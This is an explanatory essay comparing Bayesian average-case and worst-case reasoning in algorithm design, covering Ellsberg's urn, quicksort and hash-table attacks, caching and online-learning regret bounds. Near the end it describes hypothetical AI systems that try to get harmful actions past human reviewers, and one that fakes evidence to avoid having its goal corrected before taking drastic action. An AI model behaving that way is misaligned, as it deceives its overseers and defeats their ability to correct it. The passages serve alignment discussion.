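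Savage compared this to a customer who tells the butcher he'll take a duck instead of a chicken because the shop also has geese. But he didn't think the reversal was fatal to the rule, because nobody he knew of claimed that the rule picks the best act. He regarded it as a rule of thumb for people who cannot state usable probabilities. He also found the reversal natural for a group, since a committee about to agree on chicken might compromise on duck after learning that goose was available.

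### Caution from the prior and the costs

A Bayesian designer can be cautious without a worst-case rule. Suppose system A costs 10 on an ordinary input and 1,000 on an awkward one, while system B always costs 20. The designer gives a 90 per cent chance that no inputs will be awkward and a 10 per cent chance that a fifth of them will be. The expected share of awkward inputs is then 2 per cent, which is above the break-even point of 1 in 99, so the designer makes the safe choice, B, despite thinking that A will probably turn out to be cheaper.

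Each awkward input adds the same amount to A's loss, so the choice depends only on the expected share of awkward inputs, not on how uncertain the designer is about that share. Savage credited Max Woodbury with the general point that a probability of a probability reduces to its average. This holds for a single choice, but a designer who will learn from the first inputs and choose again needs to know more than the average.

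A larger possible loss also makes the Bayesian more cautious. If an awkward input cost A 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, the break-even share would fall from 1 in 99 to about 1 in 100,000. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost 1,000 can enter a higher cost in the table. In either case, the designer only needs to judge whether the share is above or below the break-even point. That is much easier than specifying a full prior over every input, though it doesn't help if the designer's estimates fall on both sides.

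The prior also helps the designer decide how much to spend on finding out the true share of awkward inputs. With the same 90 and 10 per cent chances, a survey that revealed the share would let the designer use A if there were no awkward inputs and B if there were many. The average cost would be 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11, compared with 20 for choosing B without a survey, so the survey is worth up to 9 per input. A designer who applies the minimax rule to the same two possible shares would pay nothing for it, because in the worst case they would still use B and the survey would add to the cost. Minimax regret does better here, since a designer following it would pay up to 10 per input.

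### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a choice in which many people violate the second axiom. An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone is about to draw a ball and offers you these bets.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | 0 | 0 |
| II | 0 | $100 | 0 |
| III | $100 | 0 | $100 |
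| IV | 0 | $100 | $100 |

People typically prefer I to II, and IV to III. They know that I has a one in three chance of winning and that IV has a two in three chance, while the chances for II and III depend on the unknown mix. But no prior supports both preferences, because preferring I to II implies that red is more likely than black, and preferring IV to III implies the opposite. Within each pair, both bets pay the same amount if the ball is yellow, so under the second axiom somebody who prefers I to II must also prefer III to IV.

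Bayesians usually regard these preferences as a mistake that people should correct when they notice it. Binmore recounts that Savage did this in Paris after giving inconsistent answers to a different puzzle, posed by Maurice Allais. But Ellsberg reported that some people, including Savage, kept their answers to the urn problem after thinking about the axioms.

Suspicion of whoever filled the urn does not justify both preferences. If that person left out the black balls, II is a bad bet, but III is certain to win. An urn filled in advance cannot be short of black balls for one choice and short of yellow balls for the other.

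The statistician Howard Raiffa replied by imagining two packages of bets, each decided by a coin toss. The first gives you bet I on heads and IV on tails, and the second gives you II on heads and III on tails. Someone with the typical preferences likes the first package better whichever way the coin lands. Yet whatever colour of ball is drawn, both packages give an even chance of winning $100. Raiffa concluded that it makes no sense to prefer one to the other. A defender of the typical preferences can answer that the coin stops the unknown mix of balls from affecting the chance of winning, so a preference between single bets need not carry over to a lottery between them.

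### The worst case over a set of priors

In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms that allow this answer. They still required, among other conditions, that a person can rank all acts and prefers an act that is at least as good in every state. But they weakened the requirement that a preference between two acts stay the same when a coin toss may replace either one with the same third act, applying it only when the third act has the same consequence in every state. They also added *uncertainty aversion*, which means that if a person is indifferent between two acts, a lottery between them is at least as good as either.

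Someone who satisfies these axioms acts as if they had a set of priors, C, and judged each act by its worst average over the set. In terms of costs, the rule is

$$\min_{d \in D} \; \max_{P \in C} \; \sum_{x \in X} P(x)\,c(d,x).$$

C is an *ambiguity set* when its priors are the input distributions the designer considers possible. For the urn, C could contain every prior that gives red a probability of 1/3 and black a probability from 0 to 2/3. The lowest chances of winning are then 1/3 for I, 0 for II, 1/3 for III and 2/3 for IV, so maximizing the lowest chance gives the typical preferences.

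Both sides' rules are special cases of this one. It is the average-cost rule if C contains a single prior, and the minimax rule if C contains every distribution over the inputs. Between these extremes, whether it selects A or B depends on C. If the designer considers shares of awkward inputs from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent possible, A's average cost is at most 18.91, so the rule selects A. If the range extends to 3 per cent, A's average cost could reach 39.70, so the rule selects B.

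The axioms do not determine C, just as Savage's do not determine P. In the example, only the highest p in the range matters, and raising it from 1.0 to 1.1 per cent changes the choice from A to B. A designer who couldn't state p may find it no easier to state the highest plausible p. In a footnote added in 1972, Savage called a set of priors a "tempting" way to represent opinions that a person is unsure about.

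### Plans that change halfway

Bayesians also object that preferences of this kind lead to inconsistent plans over time. Suppose someone with the set of priors above will receive $100 if the ball is yellow. If it isn't yellow, they will learn this and can then bet $100 on red or on black. They plan to bet on black, because that plan amounts to bet IV, which has a 2/3 chance of winning under every prior in the set. Planning to bet on red amounts to bet III, whose chance of winning could be as low as 1/3.

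Now they learn that the ball isn't yellow and update every prior in the set. The chance of red now ranges from 1/3 to 1, and the chance of black from 0 to 2/3. Red has the better worst case, so they switch to red. If they had foreseen the switch, and valued money in proportion to its amount, they would have paid up to about $33 in advance to remove the later choice. A Bayesian who updates a single prior in the usual way has no reason to pay, because the best choice after the news is the one they had already planned.

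One reply is to commit to the plan. Savage treated a whole policy as a single decision, and a designer can often do the same, because a program's code specifies how it will respond to each input. This doesn't protect a designer who will reconsider the code after release. Another reply is to add priors to the set until the earlier and later choices agree. In the urn, that means combining every possible chance of yellow with every possible chance of red among the remaining balls. But the worst case is then 0 for IV and 1/3 for III, so the person prefers III from the start and no longer has the preferences that the set was meant to explain.

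### Small worlds and limited time

Savage himself saw limits to the theory. Taken to its extreme, it requires a person to choose one policy for their whole life, covering everything they might ever learn. He called this "utterly ridiculous" and thought people couldn't even plan a picnic or play chess that way. In practice they have to isolate a *small world*, a simplified problem in which they can consider every possibility in advance, but he could give no precise rule for choosing that problem.

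Binmore argues that modern Bayesians have forgotten this restriction. On his reading of Savage, people arrive at a consistent prior by imagining what they would believe after each possible discovery, then revising their first impressions until all these beliefs are consistent. That becomes impossible when there are too many possible discoveries. Even a log that records only whether each of 1,000 inputs was ordinary or awkward has about 10^301 possible versions. Binmore thinks that when something happens whose consequences nobody had worked out, it can be reasonable to reconsider everything instead of mechanically updating the old prior.

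The table for A and B is a small world too. A's cost of 10 for an ordinary input may be an average over many kinds of input. If the cost is 5 for half of these inputs and 15 for the other half, the average is 10, but if it is 15 for nearly all of them, the average is about 15 and the break-even share falls from 1 in 99 to about 1 in 197. A designer who wants to avoid a prior over individual inputs may therefore need one to fill in the table.

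A more detailed prior does not always help. *The trouble with Bayes (draft)* considers a study in which 80 of 100 patients survive. Most people would estimate a survival rate of about 80 per cent. But suppose there are a million equally common types of patient, and the prior treats every survival rate as equally likely for each type, independently of the others. After the study, the expected overall rate is still only about 50.001 per cent, because 100 patients provide no information about the other types. Putting a prior on the overall rate first could fix this. The statistician who wrote the essay had hoped to construct a prior for everything, but found no general way to make such a fix for every question that might come up later.

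The theorem also ignores the time needed to think. Savage remarked that someone who believed every consequence of the axioms of mathematics could state the ten-thousandth digit of π on demand. A designer with a week to choose a sorting routine may have no time to form a detailed prior or calculate the average performance of every design under it. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* points out that the theorems require full consistency, so someone who only approximates a Bayesian does not meet their conditions.

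Bayesians can reply that an approximate answer is often good enough. If the true share of awkward inputs is 1.2 per cent, a designer who roughly estimates 0.9 per cent will choose A, which costs an average of 21.88 per input instead of 20 for B. Mistakes near the break-even point add little to the average cost, and a designer can spot large ones without a detailed prior. Worst-case designers must simplify too, because they have to decide which inputs to allow and find the worst one. Savage saw his axioms mainly as a way to "police my own decisions for consistency" and to make complicated decisions depend on simpler ones. For A and B, the simpler decision is whether you would rather bet on the next input being awkward or on drawing the one marked ball from a bag of 99.

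## Why do algorithm designers prefer guarantees for every input?

Computer scientists prefer worst-case guarantees mostly for practical reasons. They often write programs for people they will never meet, and a bound that holds for every input also holds for those people's inputs. Roughgarden gives three reasons worst-case analysis came to dominate the theory of algorithms, though he also thinks it is a poor guide to solving many important problems.

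### Guarantees for unknown users

Roughgarden's first reason is that users of an algorithm with a good guarantee don't have to work out which inputs matter in their application. Such guarantees suit general-purpose code, such as a programming language's default sorting routine. On a list of 1,024 different items, the standard version of MergeSort makes between 5,120 and 9,217 comparisons, so a programmer who knows nothing else about the list can predict the number of comparisons to within a factor of two.

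The guarantee is this informative only because MergeSort's running time varies so little. Roughgarden accepts worst-case analysis as an accurate forecast only for algorithms like this. The earlier Design A never exceeds 1,000 for any user, but someone who mostly sends ordinary inputs, which take 10, learns little from that limit.

His next reason is that worst-case bounds are often easier to prove. For example, a short proof limits the number of comparisons quicksort makes on any list. Quicksort compares items only with the current *pivot*, the item it has picked to split the list, and never compares the same two items twice. A list of n items has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so quicksort makes at most 499,500 comparisons on a list of 1,000.

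To calculate an average, the analyst has to choose a distribution, usually the one in which all orders are equally likely. Number the items from smallest to largest. Quicksort compares items i and j only if one of them is the first pivot it picks from the j − i + 1 items between them, counting both ends. The probability of that is 2/(j − i + 1), so the average number of comparisons is

$$\sum_{i<j} \frac{2}{j-i+1},$$

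which gives the earlier average of about 11,000 for 1,000 items. If the pivot is always the first item, this figure applies only to lists in random order, and the analyst has to start again for any other distribution. Roughgarden (2020), in *Distributional Analysis*, warns that analysts can often complete such proofs only for the simplest distributions, which may not be realistic. Ease of proof is a weak argument by itself, because it helps the analyst even when the resulting bound misleads the user. But a designer can't choose between two designs by an average that nobody can calculate.

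Finally, Roughgarden points out that good guarantees exist for many basic problems. Most of the algorithms in an undergraduate course run in linear or nearly linear time even in the worst case, though he concedes that the course is a cherry-picked sample. He also credits the worst-case standard with leading researchers to thousands of new algorithms, many of them useful in practice, a benefit that doesn't depend on the worst case being likely.

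### Components that other programs call

In *The Power of Noise*, Steinhardt bases his argument on how programmers build large systems. They divide a system into components, each with a *contract* that states which inputs the component accepts and what it will do with them. A good contract is one that programmers can check and many different callers can satisfy. Steinhardt argues that a contract requiring inputs to follow a particular distribution meets neither requirement.

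Suppose A's contract allows at most 1 per cent of its inputs to be awkward. Nobody can tell from a single input whether the caller is keeping to the contract, because an occasional awkward input is allowed. Only programs with a suitable mix of inputs can use A. If a website calls a billing program that calls A, the billing program can usually meet this requirement only by placing a similar one on the website.

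Changes elsewhere in a system can also alter the mix of inputs, even when the users have not changed. Suppose 5 in every 1,000 inputs are awkward, so A averages 14.95 units of work per input, less than Design B, which always needs 20. Another programmer then adds a store of past answers in front of A, which handles 90 per cent of the ordinary inputs. A now receives about 100 ordinary inputs for every 5 awkward ones, and its average rises to about 57, which makes B the better design.

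A commenter objected that almost all software handles only some inputs correctly and rejects or mishandles the rest. Steinhardt replied that restricting which inputs are allowed is different from requiring inputs to occur at particular frequencies. A calendar program can always reject 31 February, regardless of who enters it. But if a component requires 5 per cent of its inputs to be 0000 and 7 per cent to be 0001, a call from one part of the program changes which calls the other parts may make.

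The distinction is sound, but checking whether an input is permitted can take more steps than running the algorithm. Binary search, which finds an item by repeatedly halving the part of a list left to search, works only if the list is in order. It needs about 20 steps for a million items, while checking the order first would take about a million.

Another commenter said he knew of no software that requires its inputs to follow a particular distribution. Quicksort sorts every list correctly, and only its speed depends on the order of the items. On this view, expecting a certain speed is the user's own assumption and has nothing to do with modularity. Steinhardt answered that callers often rely on performance as well as correctness. For example, a compression program might usually shrink 10-kilobyte files to 2 kilobytes. If a system is designed around that size, a run of files that don't shrink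 can overload it, even though the compression program is working correctly. How far the modularity argument applies therefore depends on whether a slow or bulky answer counts as a failure. It usually does in software that controls a valve, but often doesn't in a report that runs overnight.

A Bayesian can accept much of this argument and still use a prior. A designer could choose the earlier Design M because of a prior, then publish a contract that promises only M's ceiling of 100 on any allowed input. Steinhardt gives good reasons for leaving frequencies out of the contract, but they don't justify ignoring frequencies when choosing between designs that meet it.

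### When the typical input was the wrong one

Designers who rely on typical inputs have sometimes been badly wrong about which inputs are typical. Quicksort is slow on sorted lists if its pivot is always the first item, and the slowdown gets much worse as the lists grow. At 100 million comparisons a second, this version would take about 0.3 seconds to sort a million items in random order and about 83 minutes if they were already sorted.

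Bentley and McIlroy's *Engineering a Sort Function* (1993) describes a failure of the standard sorting routine at AT&T Bell Labs, which had worked well for almost two decades. In 1991 two of their colleagues noticed that a job that should have taken minutes had been running for hours; it would have continued for weeks. The routine was slow on lists that rise steadily and then fall in the same steps, such as 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1. Bentley and McIlroy then examined a dozen Unix libraries and found that they could easily make every sorting routine take time proportional to the square of the list's length. One did so on random lists of zeros and ones. The Bell Labs routine's long record of good service had not shown that the lists that slowed it were rare enough to ignore.

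In *A Killer Adversary for Quicksort*, McIlroy (1999) later presented a program that plays the part of the opponent. A general-purpose sorting routine often relies on the calling program to compare two items instead of reading the data itself. McIlroy's program delays setting the items' values and returns comparison results that put almost everything on one side of the pivot. This works even if the routine picks its pivots at random, because the program sets the values after each random choice has taken effect. Sorting the finished list again with new random pivots would normally cause no trouble, but a routine with fixed pivots would have the same trouble with that list every time.

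Hash tables have a similar weakness. A hash table calculates a storage slot from each item's name, or *key*, and finds items quickly if the keys are spread evenly over the slots. Roughgarden notes that useful guarantees for hash tables require an assumption that rules out data specially matched to the calculation. In 2003 Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach showed that an attacker could slow down real programs by sending keys that all land in the same slot. A program can defend against this attack by choosing the slot calculation at random and keeping it secret.

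In July 2019 Cloudflare, a company that delivers and filters traffic for other websites, had an outage after ordinary traffic caused one of its own filtering rules to overload its processors. The rule contained a *regular expression*, a pattern for finding text, with several wildcards in a row that could each match any stretch of text. If two such wildcards must be followed by an equals sign and the text has none, a simple matching program tries every way of dividing the text between them before it reports no match.

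The table shows roughly how much computation each kind of failure involves. The figures for hash tables and regular expressions are calculations for simple examples, not measurements from the 2003 attacks or the Cloudflare outage.

| Case | Usual cost | Cost on a bad input | Did an opponent choose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quicksort with first item as pivot, 1,000,000 sorted items | 28 million comparisons | 500 billion | No |
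| The sorting job at Bell Labs | a few minutes | weeks | No |
| McIlroy's program against a middle-item pivot, 10,000 items | 184,000 comparisons | 25 million | Yes |
| Hash table with 10,000 slots, 10,000 keys sent to one slot | 5,000 comparisons | 50 million | Yes |
| Two wildcards and an equals sign, 1,000 characters without one | 1,000 steps | 500,000 | No |

In the cases without an opponent, a particular prior failed, and a Bayesian can reply that a better one would have given sorted lists more weight. That reply is reasonable for sorted lists, which programmers know are common, but less convincing for the list that rises and falls, which went unnoticed at Bell Labs for years. An attacker sends whatever input causes a failure, so past frequencies are little help in the cases with an opponent.

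Bentley and McIlroy responded with a new routine, without insisting on a worst-case guarantee. It picks its pivot from a sample of up to nine items, which handles many common patterns but not all. At first they refused to tune it for particular kinds of list, but then a user complained that it was slow when many items were equal. On 100,000 random zeros and ones, the new routine took about 13 seconds and the old one less than 2. The user pointed out that many people sort data precisely to bring equal items together, and Bentley and McIlroy changed the design. They guarded against bad cases but also considered which inputs were common.

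The remaining bad cases lasted a long time. *Re-engineering a qsort function (part 2)* (2022) reports tests of sorting routines from many C libraries, five of which still took quadratic time on certain lists, mostly ones with the first half reversed. A designer can avoid quadratic time without giving up Quicksort's usual speed. In 1997 David Musser proposed starting with Quicksort and, if the splits become too uneven, switching to a method that is usually slower but never takes more than order n log n time.

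### Where the worst case gives bad advice

*Linear programming* means finding the best value of a linear formula subject to linear limits, such as the most profitable mix of products that a factory's supplies allow. The possible solutions form a many-sided shape, and the best value is always at one of its corners. George Dantzig's *simplex method*, from the 1940s, moves from corner to corner, improving the value as it goes. Roughgarden reports that the method routinely solves problems with millions of variables.

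In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems on which the method takes exponential time. In their best-known example, with n variables, it visits all 2^n corners. With 50 variables, a computer that checked a million corners a second would need about 36 years. The first algorithm with a polynomial worst-case bound, the ellipsoid method, is much slower than the simplex method in practice. Someone who chose by worst-case growth alone would have picked the wrong one. (*Smoothed analysis*, which adds small random changes to each input, helps explain why the simplex method does so well.)

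The search for better worst-case guarantees eventually produced useful algorithms for linear programming. Interior-point methods, which appeared five years after the ellipsoid method, have polynomial worst-case bounds and can compete with the simplex method in practice. This supports Roughgarden's view that worst-case analysis can be useful for guiding research even when it is a bad way to choose between existing algorithms.

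Worst-case analysis has a different fault in caching, where it can fail to rank the options at all. A computer keeps copies of k blocks of data, called *pages*, in a small fast memory. If a program requests a page that isn't there, the computer has to fetch it and remove another. The *least recently used* (LRU) policy removes the page that has gone unused for longest, while *first in, first out* (FIFO) removes the page that arrived earliest. LRU usually needs fewer fetches, since programs tend to return to pages they have used recently.

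Worst-case analysis does not reveal this difference. Suppose the program uses k + 1 pages. One page is always missing from the fast memory, and an adversary who knows the policy can always request it, so every fixed policy misses every time. A policy that knew all the future requests would remove the page whose next use is furthest away, and would miss at most once in k requests. Comparing each policy with this ideal one doesn't distinguish LRU from FIFO either, because both have a worst-case ratio of k.

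A more ordinary sequence shows why LRU is better. Suppose the fast memory holds three pages and a program alternates between page A and new pages: A, B, A, C, A, D and so on. LRU always keeps A, so after the start it misses only on the new pages, which are half of the requests. FIFO regularly removes A because A has been in memory longest, and it misses two thirds of the requests. Susanne Albers and colleagues showed in 2005 that a worst-case analysis can favour LRU if the analyst limits how many different pages can appear in a stretch of requests of a given length. Their analysis still considers the worst case, but only among sequences that reuse pages, as real programs do.

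In clustering, or sorting data points into natural groups, the hardest inputs can matter little in practice. A common version of the problem is to find k centres that minimise the total squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. This is *NP-hard*, which means that an algorithm that solved every case in polynomial time could be turned into one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. Yet a simple procedure regularly finds sensible groups in real data. It assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats.

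Roughgarden suggests that clustering is hard only when it doesn't matter. People usually cluster images or proteins because they expect to find real groups, and the difficult cases may be sets of points with no groups worth finding. He describes later theoretical work that supports this idea. A designer who rejected simple clustering methods because they lack a good bound that holds for every set of points would lose useful results to avoid failures that few users would care about.

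### Designs that fit one distribution too closely

Computer scientists make a similar complaint about average-case analysis. Roughgarden warns that a designer who optimises for one distribution may *overfit*, producing a design that depends on details of the assumed distribution and may do badly if they are wrong. His first example is a game in which prizes arrive one at a time, and the player must accept each prize or lose it for good.

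Suppose there are three prizes, each equally likely to have any value from 0 to 100. The Bayes-optimal player works backwards. The last prize is worth 50 on average, so the player accepts the second only if it is worth at least 50. A player who reaches the second prize and follows this rule wins 62.5 on average, so the player accepts the first prize only if it is worth at least 62.5. This strategy wins about 69.5 on average, compared with 75 for someone who could see all three prizes in advance.

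Roughgarden objects that the strategy needs a separate threshold for each stage, and that every threshold but the last depends on the assumed distributions and their order. Ester Samuel-Cahn proved in 1984 that one threshold is enough to win, on average, at least half as much as a player who can see the future. The player sets the threshold so that the chance of at least one prize reaching it is one half, and accepts the first prize that does. The order of the prizes doesn't affect the threshold or the guarantee. In the example, the threshold is about 79.4 and the average winnings are about 44.8, more than a third less than with the optimal strategy.

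The single threshold is still calculated from a prior, and the guarantee fails if that prior is wrong about the sizes of the prizes. If the real prizes are worth at most 50, a player who accepts only prizes of at least 79.4 wins nothing, while the supposedly overfitted player takes the last prize and wins 25 on average. A rule with fewer parameters can protect against some mistakes in the prior but do worse under others.

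Another of Roughgarden's examples is finding a *clique*, a group in which everyone is connected to everyone else, in a network. In a modeled network of 10,000 people, each pair has an even chance of knowing each other, and then 1,000 of the people are all introduced to one another. Outsiders know about 5,000 people, typically give or take 50, while members of the group know about 5,500, so picking the 1,000 people with the most acquaintances almost certainly finds the group. But in a real network, some people know many others for reasons unrelated to any clique, and Roughgarden doesn't consider the method very useful in practice.

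Designs optimised for a distribution are not always so fragile. Roughgarden describes an algorithm that finds the smallest convex outline around a set of n points. If the points are spread evenly over a square, its average time is proportional to n, and if they aren't, its time is still at most of order n log n. A mistaken assumption therefore adds little to the running time. Overfitting is most dangerous when a design has no acceptable worst-case bound.

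In *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique, or do algorithms believe in unicorns?*, Barak also uses the search for a clique to explain why computer scientists think as they do. He compares Bayesians with *frequentists*, who understand probability as how often something happens over repeated trials. A frequentist would design a general procedure with some guarantee of performance on all graphs (networks). A Bayesian would care only about the graph in front of them and would use every clue in it, even though this often takes exponential time. Barak likens the frequentist to a lawmaker who writes rules for future cases, and the Bayesian to Sherlock Holmes. He places theoretical computer scientists firmly with the lawmakers, but admits that the contrast is something of a caricature.

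Like a lawmaker, the designer of an unbuilt system must have a procedure ready before the first case arrives. That doesn't settle how to choose the procedure, since a lawmaker can also write rules based on which cases seem likely. Barak himself would like a Bayesian theory of computation, in which someone with limited time could give a probability that a particular person belongs to the clique, even though the network already determines the answer.

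### Assuming the worst about systems nobody has built

People who work on *AI alignment*, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers intend, often assume that something will go as badly as possible. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), Buck Shlegeris argues that they do this for several reasons, which they often confuse with one another. His post concerns AI systems that don't exist yet, so nobody can count how often they fail.

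| Reason for assuming the worst | What it is about |
|---|---|
| Something is actively searching for your weak points | An opponent |
| Most of the possible outcomes are bad | The probabilities themselves |
| You want a solution that doesn't rest on assumptions that may be false | Ignorance, and ease of reasoning |
| Your work makes the most difference if things are worse than expected | Where to spend effort |
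| Many unlikely failures are possible, and any one would be enough | The probabilities themselves |
| People tend to plan too optimistically | Ignorance of one's own errors |

Shlegeris thinks people most often confuse the first two, and says he did so himself until shortly before he wrote the post. Suppose reviewers check an AI system's proposed actions, and the system is trying to get a harmful one approved. Catching 999 harmful actions in 1,000 would make little difference, because the system will look for the one the reviewers would miss. But the training process that produced the system isn't a search for a harmful one, so if half of the systems it might produce are safe, there is about an even chance of getting a safe one. The designer should therefore assume the worst about the actions of a hostile system but estimate probabilities for the outcome of training.

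Designers can prefer guarantees for every input because they want to avoid doubtful assumptions. Cryptographers, for example, suppose that an eavesdropper reads every message. This is usually false, but a method that keeps messages private under that assumption also works when fewer people are listening. The assumption is also simpler than a realistic account of who listens and when. Of the reasons for preferring such guarantees, avoiding doubtful assumptions is the closest to Aaronson's view that he doesn't presume to know the input distribution.

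Two of the other reasons don't require a worst-case rule. If a project can fail in 100 independent ways, each with a probability of 1 per cent, the chance that at least one occurs is about 63 per cent, which would worry an ordinary Bayesian too. The argument about effort assumes that progress raises the chance of success along an S-shaped curve. The curve is steepest at 50 per cent, where the same amount of progress improves the chance about 25 times as much as it does at 1 or 99 per cent. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely should therefore work on scenarios that are worse than they expect, but someone who thinks it is nearly certain should work on better ones.

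The reason for assuming the worst affects how someone should answer the objection that a scenario is far-fetched. If there is an opponent, Shlegeris would agree that the bad action is rare but expect the opponent to find it. If the claim is that most outcomes are bad, the two sides should argue about the probabilities. Someone who assumes the worst only to make a solution general can admit that the scenario is unlikely and still try to solve it, unless the assumption makes the problem impossible. Mary Phuong reduces the list of reasons to two questions: when should you believe that things will go badly, and when should you focus on the cases in which they do?

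Commenters on Shlegeris's post disagreed about whether worst-case assumptions make reasoning easier. One argued that a theorist who assumes the worst needs to consider only a single case, while average-case proofs are often much harder. Another replied that in machine learning the worst case is usually impossible to deal with. If the correct labels for new images could be anything, some set of labels would make every prediction wrong. A third pointed out that algorithms such as weighted majority can still achieve low regret when accurate prediction is impossible.

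This disagreement arises partly because people are considering two different tasks. Finding the design with the smallest worst-case loss is often easier than finding the one with the smallest average loss. But keeping the loss below a fixed limit on every input is harder than keeping the average below that limit, because the average can never exceed the maximum.

In the discussion, Steinhardt referred back to his 2014 modularity argument. He still thought worst-case assumptions, the subject of his doctoral thesis, were sometimes useful. In machine learning, however, he expected most of them to make the problem impossible, and he was more hopeful that assumptions based on experiments would keep holding for more advanced systems. A programmer can prove that a sorting routine handles every list, but Steinhardt knew of no technique that would make a language model reliable against every input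 an opponent might send.

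## Can the system learn its inputs once it is running?

A designer without a good prior may be able to let the system adjust to its inputs as it runs. The first inputs still arrive before it has learned anything, so the designer needs to know how badly it can perform until then. Computer scientists have studied this problem through *online learning*, in which an algorithm learns whose advice to follow, and *self-improving algorithms*, which get faster as they process more inputs. Another approach, *algorithms with predictions*, uses a forecast of the input but limits the damage if the forecast is wrong.

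### Nearly as good as the best expert

An online learning algorithm makes a series of decisions and, after each one, receives feedback on how well every option would have done. One example is the weighted majority algorithm, which combines predictions from n experts. Regret here means the algorithm's total loss minus that of the expert that did best over the whole series, rather than a comparison on a single input.

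A programmer who knows the number of rounds, T, can improve on the earlier bounds by adjusting the penalty for wrong experts to suit it. For yes-or-no predictions, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1997), in *How to Use Expert Advice*, proved that a method of this kind satisfies

$$E[M] - m \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,T \ln(n+1)} \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(n+1),$$

where E[M] is the algorithm's expected number of mistakes and m is the best expert's number. The bound holds for every sequence of answers. They also showed that no algorithm can improve the constant in the square-root term when n and T are large.

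| Predictions | Most extra mistakes, 10 experts | Most extra mistakes, 1 billion experts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 47 |
| 1,000 | 36 | 117 |
| 10,000 | 111 | 337 |

The regret grows more slowly than the number of predictions, so the regret per prediction approaches zero. The number of experts has little effect. For 1,000 predictions, going from ten experts to a billion about triples the bound.

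Steinhardt illustrates this with horse racing in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* (2014). Suppose you can see other people's bets before placing your own. After a fairly small number of races, you can be sure you have done almost as well as the best bettor, even if there are a billion bettors. You don't need to know anything about horses or assume that the races are independent, and the guarantee holds even if an opponent arranges the results.

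However, the algorithm is only guaranteed to do well relative to the other bettors, and following them will not help if they all know nothing. Suppose a billion people each toss a coin to predict whether the favourite will win each of 1,000 races. The luckiest will probably make only a little over 400 mistakes, but nobody can tell in advance who that will be, so the algorithm will make about 500. Its regret is then nearly 100, close to the limit of 117, even though none of the bettors had any skill. Cesa-Bianchi and his co-authors used experts who guess at random to show that the bound cannot be much lower.

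A program can apply the same method to designs instead of experts. It chooses at random, by weight, between the earlier designs A (a loss of 10 on ordinary inputs and 1,000 on awkward ones) and B (always 20), then reduces the weight of whichever would have had the higher loss. For losses that vary over a range R, the standard bound on expected regret is R√(½T ln n). With R = 990, n = 2 designs and T = 10,000 inputs, expected regret is at most about 58,000. If no inputs are awkward, the program's expected total loss is at most about 158,000, compared with 200,000 for always using B. If all are awkward, it is at most about 258,000, compared with 10 million for always using A.

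The program must work out how well the design it didn't use would have performed. That is easy here if it can recognise an awkward input afterwards, but many systems would have to run both designs. The bound also treats the inputs as fixed, so it doesn't account for people sending different inputs to a system that always used A.

### A Bayesian derivation that doesn't need its prior

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Steinhardt's essay that Bayesianism is the theory of knowledge behind all algorithms, not a particular set of them, so when a non-Bayesian method works, there should be a Bayesian explanation. *On Bayes Methods for On-Line Boolean Prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Helmbold and Panizza, 1998) gives one for weighted majority. It derives the algorithm from a prior and then proves bounds that hold even if the prior is wrong.

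Suppose a Bayesian believes that the correct answers are the predictions of one of the n experts, picked at random, with each answer reversed by noise with probability 1/3. The Bayesian multiplies an expert's probability by 2/3 when the expert is right and by 1/3 when the expert is wrong. A wrong expert therefore loses half of their weight relative to the experts who were right, as in the original algorithm.

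To limit the Bayesian's mistakes, consider the probability they gave to the answers that actually occurred. Each time they predicted wrongly, they had given the right answer a probability of at most 1/2, so after M mistakes the whole sequence has a probability of at most 2^−M. But they also gave each expert a starting probability of 1/n, so the sequence's probability is at least 1/n times its probability under the best expert. If that expert makes m mistakes in T rounds,

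$$2^{-M} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{n}\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{m}\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{T-m}.$$

Now suppose the Bayesian updates only after a mistake and ignores the other rounds. Then T equals M, and rearranging gives M ≤ 2.41(m + log₂ n), the same bound as before. The proof uses the prior to calculate the weights, but it holds even if no one copied an expert's predictions or added noise to them.

The choice of prior still matters. Another algorithm, Binomial Weighting, comes from the assumption that the best expert makes at most K mistakes. It has a better bound when that is true, but it can fail once every expert has made more than K mistakes, because it has then ruled them all out. To avoid this, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues put a prior on the error rate and proved bounds for the resulting algorithms that hold even when this prior is badly wrong.

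One commenter on Steinhardt's essay objected that methods without priors waste good information when there is no easy way to include it. In online learning, a programmer can include some of it through the starting weights. If one of a billion experts starts with a quarter of the total weight, log₂ n becomes log₂ 4 in the bound that compares the system with that expert, and the extra term falls from about 72 mistakes to about 5. This helps a lot if that expert turns out to be good and does little harm if not, since the bounds for the other experts rise by only about one mistake.

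Steinhardt noted that when the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, the strategy with the regret guarantee is ordinary Bayesian updating. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about what makes such a strategy trustworthy. To rely on a regret bound, you only have to assume that at least one expert is good. Bayesian methods assume that the data came from the prior, which Steinhardt thought was rarely true, even though the methods often work well.

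### When the first serious mistake may be the last

Yudkowsky also asked how Steinhardt's guarantees would apply to an AI system that improves itself. Suppose its developers train it to make people smile. While it is fairly weak, it does so by making them happy, so its record looks excellent. Once it is clever enough to see that the developers would correct its goal, it fakes the evidence they rely on. When it becomes powerful enough, it fills the universe with tiny smiling faces. Yudkowsky called this the Context Change Problem and had used it to argue against trusting an AI system on the basis of its past behaviour. He preferred a Bayesian system that is uncertain about what its programmers value and asks them when its hypotheses conflict.

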